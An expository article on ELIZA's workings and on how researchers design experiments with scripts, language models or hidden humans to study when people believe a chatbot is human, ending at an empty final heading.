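# Using a chatbot to study how people interpret machine replies and when they think they are talking to a human

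## ELIZA and the experiments Weizenbaum proposed

ELIZA is a computer program that holds typed conversations in ordinary language. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the mid-1960s, and most accounts treat it as the first chatbot. People typed on a typewriter connected to a large shared computer, which printed the replies on the same typewriter. In its best-known conversations, ELIZA plays a psychotherapist. Some people who tried it were hard to persuade that no human was writing the replies.

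In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described how the program works and, near the end, proposed a series of experiments on the people who talk to it. A participant would sit at a typewriter, believing that a person in another room was answering. The experimenter would change the replies, or the instructions given beforehand, and see how this affected the belief. Researchers have since run many similar experiments with ELIZA, later chatbots and large language models (the programs behind today's AI assistants). These experiments study how people interpret a machine's replies and what sustains or destroys the impression that a human is typing, rather than whether the machine thinks.

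### How ELIZA produces a reply

ELIZA looks for certain words in a sentence, splits the sentence around them and puts some of the pieces into a prepared template, without representing what the sentence means. It does this by following a script, a set of rules that it reads when it starts and that contains the words, the ways to split sentences and the templates. The most famous script, DOCTOR, makes the program answer roughly like a Rogerian therapist, in the sense that it mostly turns the user's own statements into prompts to say more.

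The program scans the typed sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the script's dictionary of keywords. (The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about 50.) As it scans, it makes some fixed substitutions, mostly of pronouns, such as changing "my" to "your" and "you" to "I". When it reaches a comma or full stop, it drops everything after the punctuation mark if it has already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it hasn't. It therefore works on only a single phrase.

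A phrase may contain several keywords, so the script can rank them, and the program starts with the highest. Weizenbaum's example was "I know everybody laughed at me". If the program worked from "I", it might answer "You say you know everybody laughed at you". But people who say "everybody" often have someone definite in mind, so a script that ranks "everybody" above "I" can produce the better reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". In the DOCTOR script printed with the paper, "computer" and "machine" have the top rank, 50. Someone who types "Are you a computer" gets the reply "Do computers worry you", which sounds like a therapist's question and steers the conversation away from the subject most likely to reveal that ELIZA is a program.

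Each keyword has a list of decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting up the phrase, and each decomposition rule has its own list of reassembly rules, which are frames for the reply. Weizenbaum worked through the sentence "You are very helpful":

1. The scan finds the keyword "you" and replaces it with "I". The text is now "I are very helpful".
2. The program tries the first decomposition rule listed under "you", `(0 I REMIND YOU OF 0)`. A zero stands for any number of words, including none, so the rule fits any text that contains "I remind you of". This text does not, and the rule fails.
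3. The second rule, `(0 I ARE 0)`, fits. It cuts the text into four pieces: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
4. The first reassembly rule attached to that pattern is `(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4)`. The 4 calls for the fourth piece, and the program types "What makes you think I am very helpful".
5. The program records that it has used this frame. The next input that fits the same pattern gets "Does it please you to believe I am", followed by whatever the fourth piece is, and two more frames follow before the first comes round again.

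These steps don't depend on what "very helpful" means. The same rules would turn "You are made of cheese" (an invented input) into "What makes you think I am made of cheese", which a willing reader could take for dry humour.

Many inputs contain no keyword. The program answers these either with a stock remark such as "Please go on" or by drawing on a small memory. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword, the program stores a reworked copy of the phrase, which it can use later when an input has no keyword. In Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, a patient types early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", which is not a keyword, and the program responds with what looks like insight, asking whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. In a 1967 follow-up paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum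 pointed out that this last reply is the only one in the conversation with any real link to what came before the previous line, so readers who found the rest coherent had supplied the coherence themselves.

That sample conversation is a poor guide to how ordinary participants fare, though. Jeff Shrager, who has spent years tracing ELIZA's history, judges in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (2021) that Weizenbaum almost certainly made up the conversation for the paper, or at least heavily edited a real one. *Conversations about conversational code* (Digital Humanities Now, 2026), which summarises a four-year study of the source code by Mark Marino and colleagues, also lists edited conversations among the discrepancies between the published account and the archive.

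### Why a script makes the program useful for experiments

Weizenbaum stressed that a script is data, not part of the program. By 1966, scripts existed in Welsh and German. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who worked through the archival material for a book on ELIZA, found traces of others, including one for teaching mathematics, one about a poet's work and a parody of Richard Nixon. They insist that ELIZA, the program, is different from DOCTOR, the therapist script. Sixty years of imitations had blurred this distinction by building the therapist into the program.

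Because the script is separate from the program, an experimenter can change one part of the script and keep everything else the same. Two groups of participants can use the same typewriter and the same program, with scripts that differ in a single line. For instance, an experimenter could delete the entry for "computer" from one script and see whether participants start to doubt sooner. The change is easy to make. Typing EDIT pauses the program and opens the script, and the conversation then resumes under the new rules.

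The replies are also more repeatable than Weizenbaum's description suggests. He wrote that the program picks at random among the four frames for a stored phrase. In 2021 Shrager and an MIT archivist found a printout of an early version of the source code, which contains no random choice at that point. According to Hay, in *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, the pick depends on a calculation from the last word of the input. Shrager explains that a counter runs repeatedly from 1 to 4, and the program uses a stored phrase only if the counter stands at 4 and the input has no keyword. So two participants who typed exactly the same lines to a freshly started copy of this version would get the same replies, which even a well-trained human confederate could not guarantee. If the participants then disagreed about their partner, the difference would have to lie in them or in what the experimenter had told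 them.

ELIZA discards everything the participant types except the few phrases it stores, and Weizenbaum made clear that no script can change this. Researchers could use ELIZA as it stands to test whether people notice that their partner never draws a conclusion from anything they say. Comparing such a partner with one that does draw conclusions would require a second program.

Anyone who wants to use the original ELIZA also has to specify which version, since Berry and colleagues count at least five major ones between 1965 and 1968. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) report in *ELIZA Reanimated* that the recovered code ran again in December 2024, on software that emulates the IBM 7094 of the time, after they fixed errors and wrote several missing functions. Anyone can now download and run it, but it lacks some features in the 1966 description, including the ability to abandon one keyword and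 try the next.

### The 1966 proposal

Weizenbaum's proposal fills one paragraph on page 42 of the paper. It begins with a participant who finds it credible that the replies come from a person at a similar typewriter in another room. Weizenbaum uses "credibility" more broadly to mean how far a person accepts a machine's output as what it appears to be, whether the words of a human or of something that understands.

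Weizenbaum first asked how to write a script that would keep participants believing over a long period that they were talking to a human. Such an experiment would vary the script and measure how long the belief lasts. DOCTOR is weak here because its printed version has only four stock remarks for inputs without a keyword. A participant who talks for an hour in short, unhelpful sentences will see them again and again.

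Weizenbaum then asked how to degrade the program's performance systematically, so as to reach "controlled and predictable thresholds of credibility". This means making the replies worse on purpose and by known amounts. An experimenter might replace one reply in ten with an irrelevant one, then one in five, and look for the credibility threshold, the point at which half the participants stop believing they are talking to a human. Finding this threshold for one group after the experiment is fairly easy, but Weizenbaum wanted to predict when the next group would stop believing, which requires some explanation of why people stop.

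Weizenbaum's next proposed topic was the role of the initial instruction. A year later, he wrote that newcomers to DOCTOR were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to step out of the role. When people did step out of it, the quality of the replies fell quickly. The instruction therefore helps the program by keeping participants to the kind of talk its rules can handle. It also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a participant who confides in the program for half an hour may believe in it or may simply be following the instruction. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to vary the instruction while keeping the script the same.

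In his fourth question, Weizenbaum asks what a participant comes to believe about the machine when he knows from the start that he is talking to one. The participant can still come to think that it understands him, remembers what he said or has sound judgment. The best-known case is Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program but asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Later writers used the term "ELIZA effect" for this tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has.

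Finally, Weizenbaum asked what experimental design would make the whole thing "more nearly rigorous and airtight". He had reason to ask, because his evidence established little more than that some subjects had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He did not say how many subjects there were, how many of them were hard to convince, what they had been told, or how long they had talked. He also did not say how often people in the same position would doubt a real human, and without that figure nobody can tell whether ELIZA did well.

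Weizenbaum called their reaction a striking form of Turing's test. The British mathematician Alan Turing described this test in 1950 as the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and has to work out which is which. In the first version, the players are a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

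Turing's interrogator knows there is something to find out, spends five minutes trying to find it out, and can compare two players. Weizenbaum's subject, like ELIZA's users, has only one partner and may have no reason to suspect anything, so a program could easily fool the subject but not the interrogator. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that the two men also wanted to learn different things. Turing was asking whether a machine could learn to do what people regard as intelligent, and in Gonçalves's reading he would have ruled out a machine built specifically to pass. Weizenbaum asked instead how easily people are misled. Gonçalves regards this as a distortion of the test. His complaint has some force against how people have since judged AI, but not against a study of human belief, where the participant's error is what is being measured. Turing himself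 wrote in a 1948 report, quoted by Gonçalves, that whether we see intelligence in an object depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the object.

Weizenbaum wanted the experiments because people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output. Whoever is responsible for such a decision, he wrote, has to judge whether to believe the output, much as a participant typing to ELIZA does. The program had shown how easily a machine can create an illusion of understanding, and a person who thinks that a machine understands may go on to trust its judgment. "A certain danger lurks there", he added. The step from understanding to trust was a conjecture, which he hedged with a "perhaps", but it explains why he cared about participants who know that they are dealing with a machine. Anyone who used a computer at work was ordinarily in that situation.

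### How belief survives odd replies, and how it ends

Weizenbaum also offered a theory of why people found ELIZA convincing. He had the program play a therapist because a psychiatrist is one of the few conversational partners who can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he answers "Tell me about boats", you assume he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum emphasised that it is the speaker who makes this assumption. It may be false even with a real psychiatrist, but it preserves the speaker's sense that someone is listening, and the speaker defends that impression by crediting the partner with knowledge, insight and the power to reason.

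The speaker's image of the partner stays intact as long as the replies fit the speaker's assumptions. A reply that is hard to fit in may even improve the image, because the speaker invents an explanation that makes more complicated readings of later replies seem reasonable. But the defence can fail when the accumulated explanations become too massive or start to contradict each other. The whole image may then crumble and be replaced by another, for example that the partner is not as smart as the speaker thought. Weizenbaum was describing talk between humans here, and he extended the idea to machines by replacing "plausibility" with "credibility". He repeated the passage almost word for word in 1967 and gave no data for it in either paper.

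An experiment could test the hypothesis that, as odd replies accumulate, a participant's confidence in the partner stays level or rises, and then drops abruptly. The rival hypothesis is that participants treat each odd reply as weak evidence against the partner, so their confidence falls a little each time.

Group averages do not show whether people stop believing suddenly or gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten participants are all fully convinced at the start and that each stops believing suddenly: one after the second odd reply, two after the third, two after the fourth, two after the fifth, and one each after the sixth, seventh and eighth. The share who still believe after each of these replies is then 90, 70, 50, 30, 20, 10 and 0 per cent. On a graph, this looks like a gradual decline with a credibility threshold at four odd replies, even though every participant stopped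 believing suddenly. To tell the difference, the experimenter has to follow each person's belief through the conversation without planting doubt by asking about it.

The account also predicts that participants should offer their most elaborate explanations of what the partner meant just before the collapse. Under the rival view, explanations should become sparser as confidence falls. Recording people as they think aloud while reading the replies could show which view is right.

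The hypothesis, as Weizenbaum left it, has two problems. First, it fits almost any result, because an odd reply may damage the participant's image of the partner, leave it alone or improve it. An experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand which replies count as odd, preferably by having other people rate them, and how sudden a drop counts as a collapse. Second, belief that the partner is human and belief that the partner understands may fail at different points. A participant may decide that the therapist is a fool but still be sure that the therapist is human. In Weizenbaum's own example of a collapse, the speaker only revises his opinion of how clever the partner is. A study that measures only one of these beliefs could miss the collapse or put it in the wrong place.

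### Was ELIZA built for this?

Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum meant to build a platform for research on how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a computer tells them. In this account DOCTOR was only the demonstration, whereas the usual story is that Weizenbaum set out to make a machine that talked like a therapist.

Shrager starts with the paper's full title, which calls ELIZA a program "For the Study of Natural Language Communication Between Man And Machine", and then turns to the page 42 paragraph. In a 1962 article on a program for a board game, Weizenbaum was already less interested in the algorithm than in the observers, and suggested scoring such programs by how many people they fool and for how long. The most striking item is Weizenbaum's signed outline for a second paper, which he apparently meant to appear alongside the 1966 paper but never finished.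 ELIZAGEN, the website on the program's history that Shrager curates, announced in March 2024 that the outline had been found in the MIT archives. The outline opens with understanding and misunderstanding, and Weizenbaum observes that one or both parties to a conversation can feel understood when the other has grasped only a fragment of what they said. It then covers experiments on miscommunication and on repair (how speakers fix a misunderstanding), followed by uses in teaching, and ends with the instruction "Build a mathematical model".

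Weizenbaum's later recollections suggest otherwise. Pamela McCorduck interviewed him for *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of artificial intelligence. By her account, he had written a short, tricky program that answered simple questions, wondered whether simple rules could produce seemingly complex replies, and arrived at ELIZA, whose purpose was to simulate or caricature a session with a Rogerian analyst. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because it dates from more than a decade after the event and the statement of purpose is McCorduck's, with only the word "caricature" credited to Weizenbaum. Shrager quotes Weizenbaum directly only on why a therapist made a convenient disguise. That explains the choice of DOCTOR but gives little insight into why he built a program that could run any script.

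The 1967 paper is harder to reconcile with Shrager's view, because it is early and Weizenbaum wrote it himself. He said that much of the motivation for the work came from attempts to program a computer to understand what a human might say to it. He granted that DOCTOR "may be useful as an instrument for the analysis of two-person conversations", but said in the same sentence that its aim had to change from hiding misunderstanding to revealing it, which is an engineer's goal. Most of the 1966 paper's pages are also about engineering, covering keywords, lists and rules, and it closes with plans for a program that stores facts and builds up a model of the person talking to it.

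The documents best fit the view that Weizenbaum had several purposes. He had a general tool for processing text, wanted machines that understood more, and took the idea of using the tool for experiments on people seriously enough to sketch a whole paper about them. The outline is good evidence that the page 42 questions were more than a passing remark, but it doesn't show that they were his reason for building ELIZA. Lane and colleagues, including Shrager, similarly describe ELIZA as both an exploration of computing with symbols and a platform for experiments on conversation. They leave open whether Weizenbaum meant it as a piece of artificial intelligence or as a criticism of the field.

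Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, and according to Shrager the outline never got past the draft stage. At MIT, ELIZA was used mainly for teaching, and Paul Hayward, Edwin Taylor and others developed it as a tutor. The first people to use ELIZA for research on conversation were a group of psychiatrists at Massachusetts General Hospital, who wrote their own script for it.

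## Choosing what produces the replies

An experimenter who takes up Weizenbaum's questions must first decide whether the replies will come from a scripted program, a large language model, a hidden person, or a mixture of these. The choice determines how precisely the experimenter can alter the replies, whether anyone can reproduce them, and how long participants are likely to find their partner believable.

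### The hospital experiment of 1967

In their two-part paper *Man-machine natural language exchanges based on selected features of unrestricted input* (*Journal of Psychiatric Research*, 1967), Gardner Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch of Massachusetts General Hospital made an early case for using a program. When two people talk, each adjusts to the other. If one patient opens up and the next does not, the patients may differ, or the interviewer may have been warmer to the first. A program removes the second possibility. In a phrase that Shrager quotes, it "allows the stabilization of one party in dyadic communication", meaning communication between two people.

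The program applies the same rules for replying to every participant. Participants who type different things get different answers, but the researcher knows that the difference began with the participants. The hospital group also regarded each program as a simplified model of a two-person conversation, useful for building and testing theories, and warned that disputes over whether the computer was intelligent could distract people from this use.

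The researchers ran Weizenbaum's program with a slightly modified script called YapYap. Berry and Ciston (2024) reprint a short exchange from the second part of the paper. A subject types "I have been very depressed" and gets a request to say more about these feelings. The subject says the feelings usually start on going to work, and gets a request for a little more detail. Both replies would suit almost any complaint.

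Later accounts support the argument for the method, but they don't show how well this worked as a disguise. Neither Shrager nor Berry and Ciston report how many people took part, what the researchers told them, or how many thought a human was answering. Shrager also says that the group was not explicitly studying how people interpret a machine.

The materials have survived better than the results. By March 2024, researchers had found printouts of the participants' conversations, along with the YapYap script, in the papers of Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who worked with the hospital group in 1967 and 1968. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, these are the only known conversations between real people and the original program, apart from the doubtful one that Weizenbaum published. The script reproduced the conversations exactly, so researchers can inspect, rule by rule, how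 the program produced its replies in a 1967 experiment.

### The options compared

| What produces the replies | What the experimenter controls | Can a run be repeated exactly? | How believable are the replies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based script | Every rule and template | Yes, with the same version, starting state and inputs | Good in a narrow role, poor outside it |
| Language model with a fixed prompt | Instructions, settings and version, but not each reply | Only with a saved model and tightly controlled software | Good on most subjects, but the model may admit to being a machine |
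| Hidden person | Instructions, and a list of permitted replies if there is one | No | Usually good, though long delays or stiff wording can arouse doubt |
| Mixture | Depends on which part produces the reply | Only the scripted part, unless the rest is also fixed | Good if participants don't notice the joins |

To compare two groups, an experimenter only needs both to face the same rules or, with a language model, the same probabilities. The replies need not be exactly repeatable, because participants never type the same things anyway. Exact repetition matters for finding out why a participant received a strange reply. It also lets an experimenter rerun a recorded conversation with one rule changed and see at which line the replies would have begun to differ.

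Whether people believe they are talking to a human depends on the situation as well as the replies. At Bolt Beranek and Newman, a consulting company, a vice president mistook a Lisp version of DOCTOR for his colleague Daniel Bobrow. He had come in on a Saturday morning and found a note on the teletype with instructions for users to type their messages there. Unlike the interrogator in Turing's test, he had no reason to suspect that a program was replying.

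### The restored ELIZA as a partner

The restoration of the original code, which Lane and colleagues published in 2025, gives experimenters a partner whose every reply they can trace to a rule. The restorers demonstrated this by adding a rule to the running program that answered any sentence beginning with "hi" by typing "goodbye" and repeating the rest. When they typed "hi to all my friends", the new rule did not fire because "my" had a higher rank and its own rule took over. After they raised the rank of "hi" to 9, the same input produced "Goodbye to all your friends". Nobody could identify the cause of a language model's reply so simply.

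In their demonstration, they replaced one of the four reply frames for "your" and then had to type "your spoon is too big" four times before the new frame appeared, because the program goes through the frames in order. If an experimenter rewrites one frame, many participants may never see it. The logs should therefore record how often each participant saw the altered reply, not just which script the participant received.

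About 96 per cent of the running code is as the researchers found it, including faults that would ruin an experiment. The program crashes on input containing numbers, such as "you are 999 today". If a participant presses the return key on an empty line, it prompts for the number of the new script. A plus sign switches it into a mode for editing rules, where it displays "Please instruct me". The printed 1966 script also contains rules that this version cannot carry out. When the restorers typed in the famous conversation from Weizenbaum's paper, "He says I'm depressed much of the time" produced a string of symbols, and a line about the patient's father produced "= DIT".

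The restorers kept the number fault because they wanted an authentic program. An experimenter has different priorities and could put a small filter in front of the program to turn digits into words and block empty lines and command symbols. The filter then becomes part of the system participants talk to, so the experimenter should publish it with the script. Alternatively, the experimenter could use a modern copy. According to ELIZAGEN, Anthony Hay's C++ version follows the 1966 description and reproduces the published conversation exactly, and Steve Goodwin presented a line-by-line JavaScript rewrite of the original code in February 2026. JavaScript runs in web browsers, so Goodwin's version is the more convenient starting point for an online study.

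Many other programs called ELIZA are looser imitations. *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving*, a 2020 study with older adults, compared a self-help program called MYLO with a web version of ELIZA that opens with "Hello, let's talk". Results from that version may not apply to Weizenbaum's. Any comparison of conversation partners needs matching interfaces, so that participants judge the conversation rather than the screen. The researchers therefore changed ELIZA's layout and method of typing to match MYLO's.

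### A hidden person playing the machine

In the Wizard of Oz method, participants believe they are using a machine, but a hidden person produces some or all of its replies. The name refers to the wizard in L. Frank Baum's story, who turns out to be an ordinary man behind a screen. John Kelley, a psychologist then at Johns Hopkins University, introduced the method around 1980 while developing a calendar program meant to accept ordinary English. Kelley first answered users by hand, used their messages to build up the program's dictionary, and then let the program gradually take over.

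Researchers had people stand in for machines before the practice had a name. Jeff Barnett, who worked on speech recognition at the System Development Corporation in California, recalls a study from the late 1960s in which a person pretended to be a voice recognition system on a noisy line. In a note on *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, Barnett says that a version of ELIZA with a suitable script produced a very similar dialogue about the state of a computer.

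A hidden person can do things that ELIZA's rules cannot, such as drawing a conclusion from something the participant said ten minutes earlier or repairing a misunderstanding. An experimenter can therefore test how people treat a machine with an ability that no available program has. This was the method's main attraction in the 1980s, but it matters much less now that language models exist. A person can still follow an instruction such as "misunderstand every fifth message in a plausible way" and judge what would be plausible at that moment.

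Using a hidden person gives up the stability that the hospital group wanted. People tire, get better with practice, and warm to some participants more than others. Small differences in wording can matter too. In *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand*, Zoltan-Ford (1991) had people use four versions of an inventory program that differed in vocabulary and phrase length. Users tended to match the length of what they read. If a hidden person writes longer replies to one group, that group will probably write longer messages back, and the experimenter may mistake this for an effect of the experiment.

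To limit the problem, an experimenter can write the permitted replies in advance, set rules for choosing among them, and not tell the hidden person what each participant has been told. A program can delay each reply by a set time so that delays don't depend on typing speed. But each restriction makes the person more like a script and less able to respond to anything unexpected.

Having hidden people write replies also lets researchers measure how often participants doubt that a real human is human, a figure Weizenbaum left out. Open Culture's *Before ChatGPT, There Was ELIZA* (2024) describes a University of California San Diego study in which participants correctly identified other humans in only 63 per cent of conversations.

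### Why a language model is hard to hold still

A language model can talk about nearly anything, which removes ELIZA's greatest weakness as a conversation partner. But its replies come from billions of learned numbers rather than rules someone can read, so the experimenter has to write a prompt and test it to find out what it does.

The first source of variation is deliberate. A model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. If *p* is a token's original probability and *T* is the temperature, its new probability is proportional to *p* to the power 1/*T*. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to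 about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

Replies often vary even when the temperature is set to zero, which should make them repeatable. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then gave Feynman's birthplace as either "Queens, New York" or "New York City". They differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the computer groups its sums. This changes the rounding slightly, which can tip a near tie between two tokens. When the team used calculation routines that gave the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a live conversation,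 a single changed word can alter the participant's next message and everything after it.

Companies also change the models behind their services. A general model name may point to one version when a study begins and another before it ends. If the experimenter tests one group in March and another in June, the groups may have talked to different models. Testing both groups side by side from the first day protects the comparison, because any update then affects both, although the result describes a blend of two models. A dated version is better where the company offers one, but the company will eventually withdraw it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its programming interface in July 2025, less than four months after San Diego researchers had posted a widely reported test of whether people could tell it from a human. Outside researchers can no longer rerun that test with the same model, although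 anyone can still rerun the 1967 hospital script.

A model may also refuse to pose as a human. Developers train many models to admit to being AI when someone sincerely asks, and Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models require this even when the model is playing a character. A persona prompt, which tells a model to talk like a particular kind of person, may or may not override this training. The model will make this admission mainly to participants who were already suspicious enough to ask, so excluding their conversations as technical failures would distort the results. Suppose 60 of 100 participants believe their partner is human, and the model has admitted to being AI to 20 of the other 40. Excluding those 20 would raise the share of believers from 60 to 75 per cent. The experimenter should include them in the results, and should find out before the study how often the model admits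 to being AI by asking it many times, in different words, whether it is human.

### Making a language-model study repeatable

The most secure way to keep the model from changing is to use one with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the learned numbers and run the model on their own machines. The experimenter can then keep a copy that no company can update or retire. Repeating the replies exactly also requires the same software, similar hardware, and either temperature zero or a recorded seed, the number that starts the random draws. For most studies of belief, using a model that stays the same matters more than using the most capable one, so an open-weight model is a sensible default. A closed model makes sense when the study is about that particular product.

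The experimenter should record the model's exact version, the full prompt, the settings, the dates, every message with its time of arrival, and anything the software added or removed without the participant seeing it. Even if the model is retired and can't be run again, these logs let other researchers check what participants read and show the same conversations to new readers.

An experiment usually needs several prompts per condition, even if every prompt is saved. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a curt partner seems more human than a friendly one, and writes one prompt for each. Any difference might come from incidental wording, such as a phrase in one prompt that encourages jokes. Adding participants won't fix this, because everyone in a condition gets the same prompt. If the share of participants who think they are talking to a human varies between equally good prompts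 with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (an invented figure), the choice of prompts alone gives the difference between the two conditions a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. With eight prompts per condition, this falls to √(2 × 10²/8), or 5 points. The analysis then has to treat the prompts as a sample, just as it treats the participants. One ELIZA script or one hidden person per condition is rarely enough either, for the same reason.

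### Mixing the methods

Using a language model to write material for a script can let the script cover more subjects while still controlling the replies. Shrager had ChatGPT produce statements about George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, wrote a program that turned them into an ELIZA script, and ran the script on Hay's copy of ELIZA. ChatGPT produced the statements before the conversation started, so its randomness could not affect the replies. An experimenter could likewise have a language model write several hundred stock remarks to replace DOCTOR's four, and read each one before using it. Participants might then take much longer to notice repetition, and the experimenter would still know what caused each reply.

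Other mixtures combine sources during the conversation. A few fixed rules can detect questions such as "Are you a bot?" and return a prepared answer, while the language model handles everything else. This prevents unplanned admissions that the chatbot is a machine, provided that the rules cover the many ways of asking. Alternatively, a hidden person can approve each of the model's drafts before it is sent, which prevents some serious mistakes but brings back human inconsistency and delay. In both arrangements, participants may notice a sudden change of style or speed when the source changes. The experimenter should therefore log which part produced each reply and check whether participants' doubts cluster around these changes.

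## Deciding what to tell participants about their partner

Before the first message, the experimenter has to tell participants something about who or what will answer, even if only where to sit and what to type. Weizenbaum told newcomers to play the part of a psychiatrist's patient, and DOCTOR's replies made little sense outside that role. If someone types "What time is it" (an invented input), the 1966 script replies "Why do you ask", which makes sense coming from a therapist but from almost nobody else.

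Weizenbaum observed that ordinary conversation also breaks down when one person is wrong about what the other is doing, as in many comedies of error. Strangers usually begin by working out a shared framework, and their conversation runs smoothly only after that. DOCTOR couldn't do this, so the instruction supplied the framework in advance.

The instruction also carried a hint about the partner, since being asked to pretend to talk to a psychiatrist suggests that no psychiatrist is there. An experimenter can test the effects of the role and the belief about the partner separately. Giving every group the role and changing only the sentence about who is answering would show the effect of the belief. If that sentence stayed the same and only half the participants got the role, the results would show how much of DOCTOR's success came from people's willingness to play along, which Weizenbaum never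 measured. Most of the later experiments vary what participants are told about the partner.

### Human, machine, either or nothing

Participants who are told that their partner is human start out more or less convinced, so the experimenter can observe how long they believe it and what changes their minds. Weizenbaum had this situation in mind for his first two questions. The statement is false whenever a program is answering, which raises ethical problems. It can also make participants suspicious, because people rarely announce that they are human and a participant may wonder why it needed saying.

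Participants who are told that their partner is a machine can't be mistaking it for a human when they attribute understanding or sympathy to it. They also serve as a comparison group for the other participants. Without them, an experimenter who finds that people confide in a partner described as human can't tell whether that description affected them.

Telling participants that their partner could be a human or a chatbot makes them try to work out which it is. They look for flaws, ask trick questions and read each reply as evidence. That suits a test of whether people can identify a machine, but it shows little about whether they would have become suspicious on their own.

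Telling participants nothing about their partner shows what they assume from the setting. The vice president who mistook a program for Daniel Bobrow had no information about his partner except the teletype in front of him. But these assumptions change with time and place. A person typing into a company's chat window in 2026 may well expect a bot, so participants who were told nothing in two studies forty years apart were not in the same position. The experimenter should at least ask participants at the end what they had assumed.

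In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), participants read relationship advice written by either people or GPT-4, under a human label, an AI label or no label. On a five-point scale, they rated the quality of GPT-4's advice 4.13 with the human label, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 with the AI label. Readers given no label responded much like those told that a human had written the advice. But the differences between labels were not significant in the researchers' test. The researchers had also picked the 50 most human-sounding texts from each source, so with other texts, readers given no label might well have made a different assumption about the author.

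The wording of the label also matters. If participants prefer a partner labeled "human expert" to one labeled "AI", they may be responding to the expertise rather than to the partner being human. They may also assume that "AI" means more than the researcher intended. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. Labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy, even when they were true or human-made, because participants assumed that AI had written them entirely. Disclosing that AI only helped may not avoid this effect. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), participants found medical advice less empathic and less reliable when it was labeled "AI" than when it was labeled "human". A label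 crediting both a human and an AI did no better than "AI" alone.

### Separating the words from the label

If participants know whether their partner is a human or a chatbot and prefer the human, they may dislike what the chatbot writes or the idea of talking to a chatbot. To separate these explanations, the experimenter has to vary the actual source (who or what writes the replies) independently of the stated source (who or what participants are told writes them). This gives four groups, two of which receive false information. The table shows invented average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well participants felt their partner understood them.

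| | Participants hear "human" | Participants hear "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| A human writes the replies | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| A machine writes the replies | 5.6 | 4.6 |

The difference between the rows is the effect of the words. The machine's replies average 5.1, which is 0.4 points higher than the human's 4.7. The difference between the columns is the effect of the label. The label "machine" lowers the average score by 0.8 points, from 5.3 to 4.5. An experimenter who used only truthful labels would compare the human's 5.0 with the machine's 4.6 and might conclude that the machine writes less well, although its replies score higher in both columns.

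The label also lowers ratings of the machine's replies more (1.0 point) than ratings of the human's (0.6). This difference between differences, called an interaction, is harder to establish. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each group has 100 people, the standard error is 1.5/√100, or 0.15, for the average label effect and twice that, 0.30, for the interaction. The average label effect of 0.8 would be clear, but the interaction of 0.4 would not. Halving the interaction's standard error would take four times as many participants.

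Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, used this design with a game rather than a conversation. Pairs played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Both do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to exploit the other. Of 698 people recruited online, 350 played with another person and 348 with a bot running a learning algorithm called S++. About half of each group was told the truth about their partner.

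People cooperated in 46 per cent of decisions with the bot and 41 per cent with a human, mainly because cooperation between humans fell over the rounds and cooperation with the bot did not. But when they were told their partner was a bot, whether or not it was, they cooperated about ten percentage points less, enough to cancel the bot's advantage. This difference wasn't detectable in the first round but appeared in the second and third, even among players whose partners had made the same choices so far. The researchers told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that people did better when they treated it like a human. These participants behaved much like those who were told only that it was a bot.

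The best-known study of written replies is *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024). Participants described a difficult emotional situation and received a response from either Bing Chat, then Microsoft's chatbot, or a person, with a source label that could be true or false. The chatbot detected emotions better and its responses made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard if they thought a response came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, a later study that reviews this work, reports that the two sources did equally well when both were labelled truthfully. If Yin and colleagues had used only truthful labels, they would have found no difference and missed the two opposing effects.

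### When the conversation itself changes

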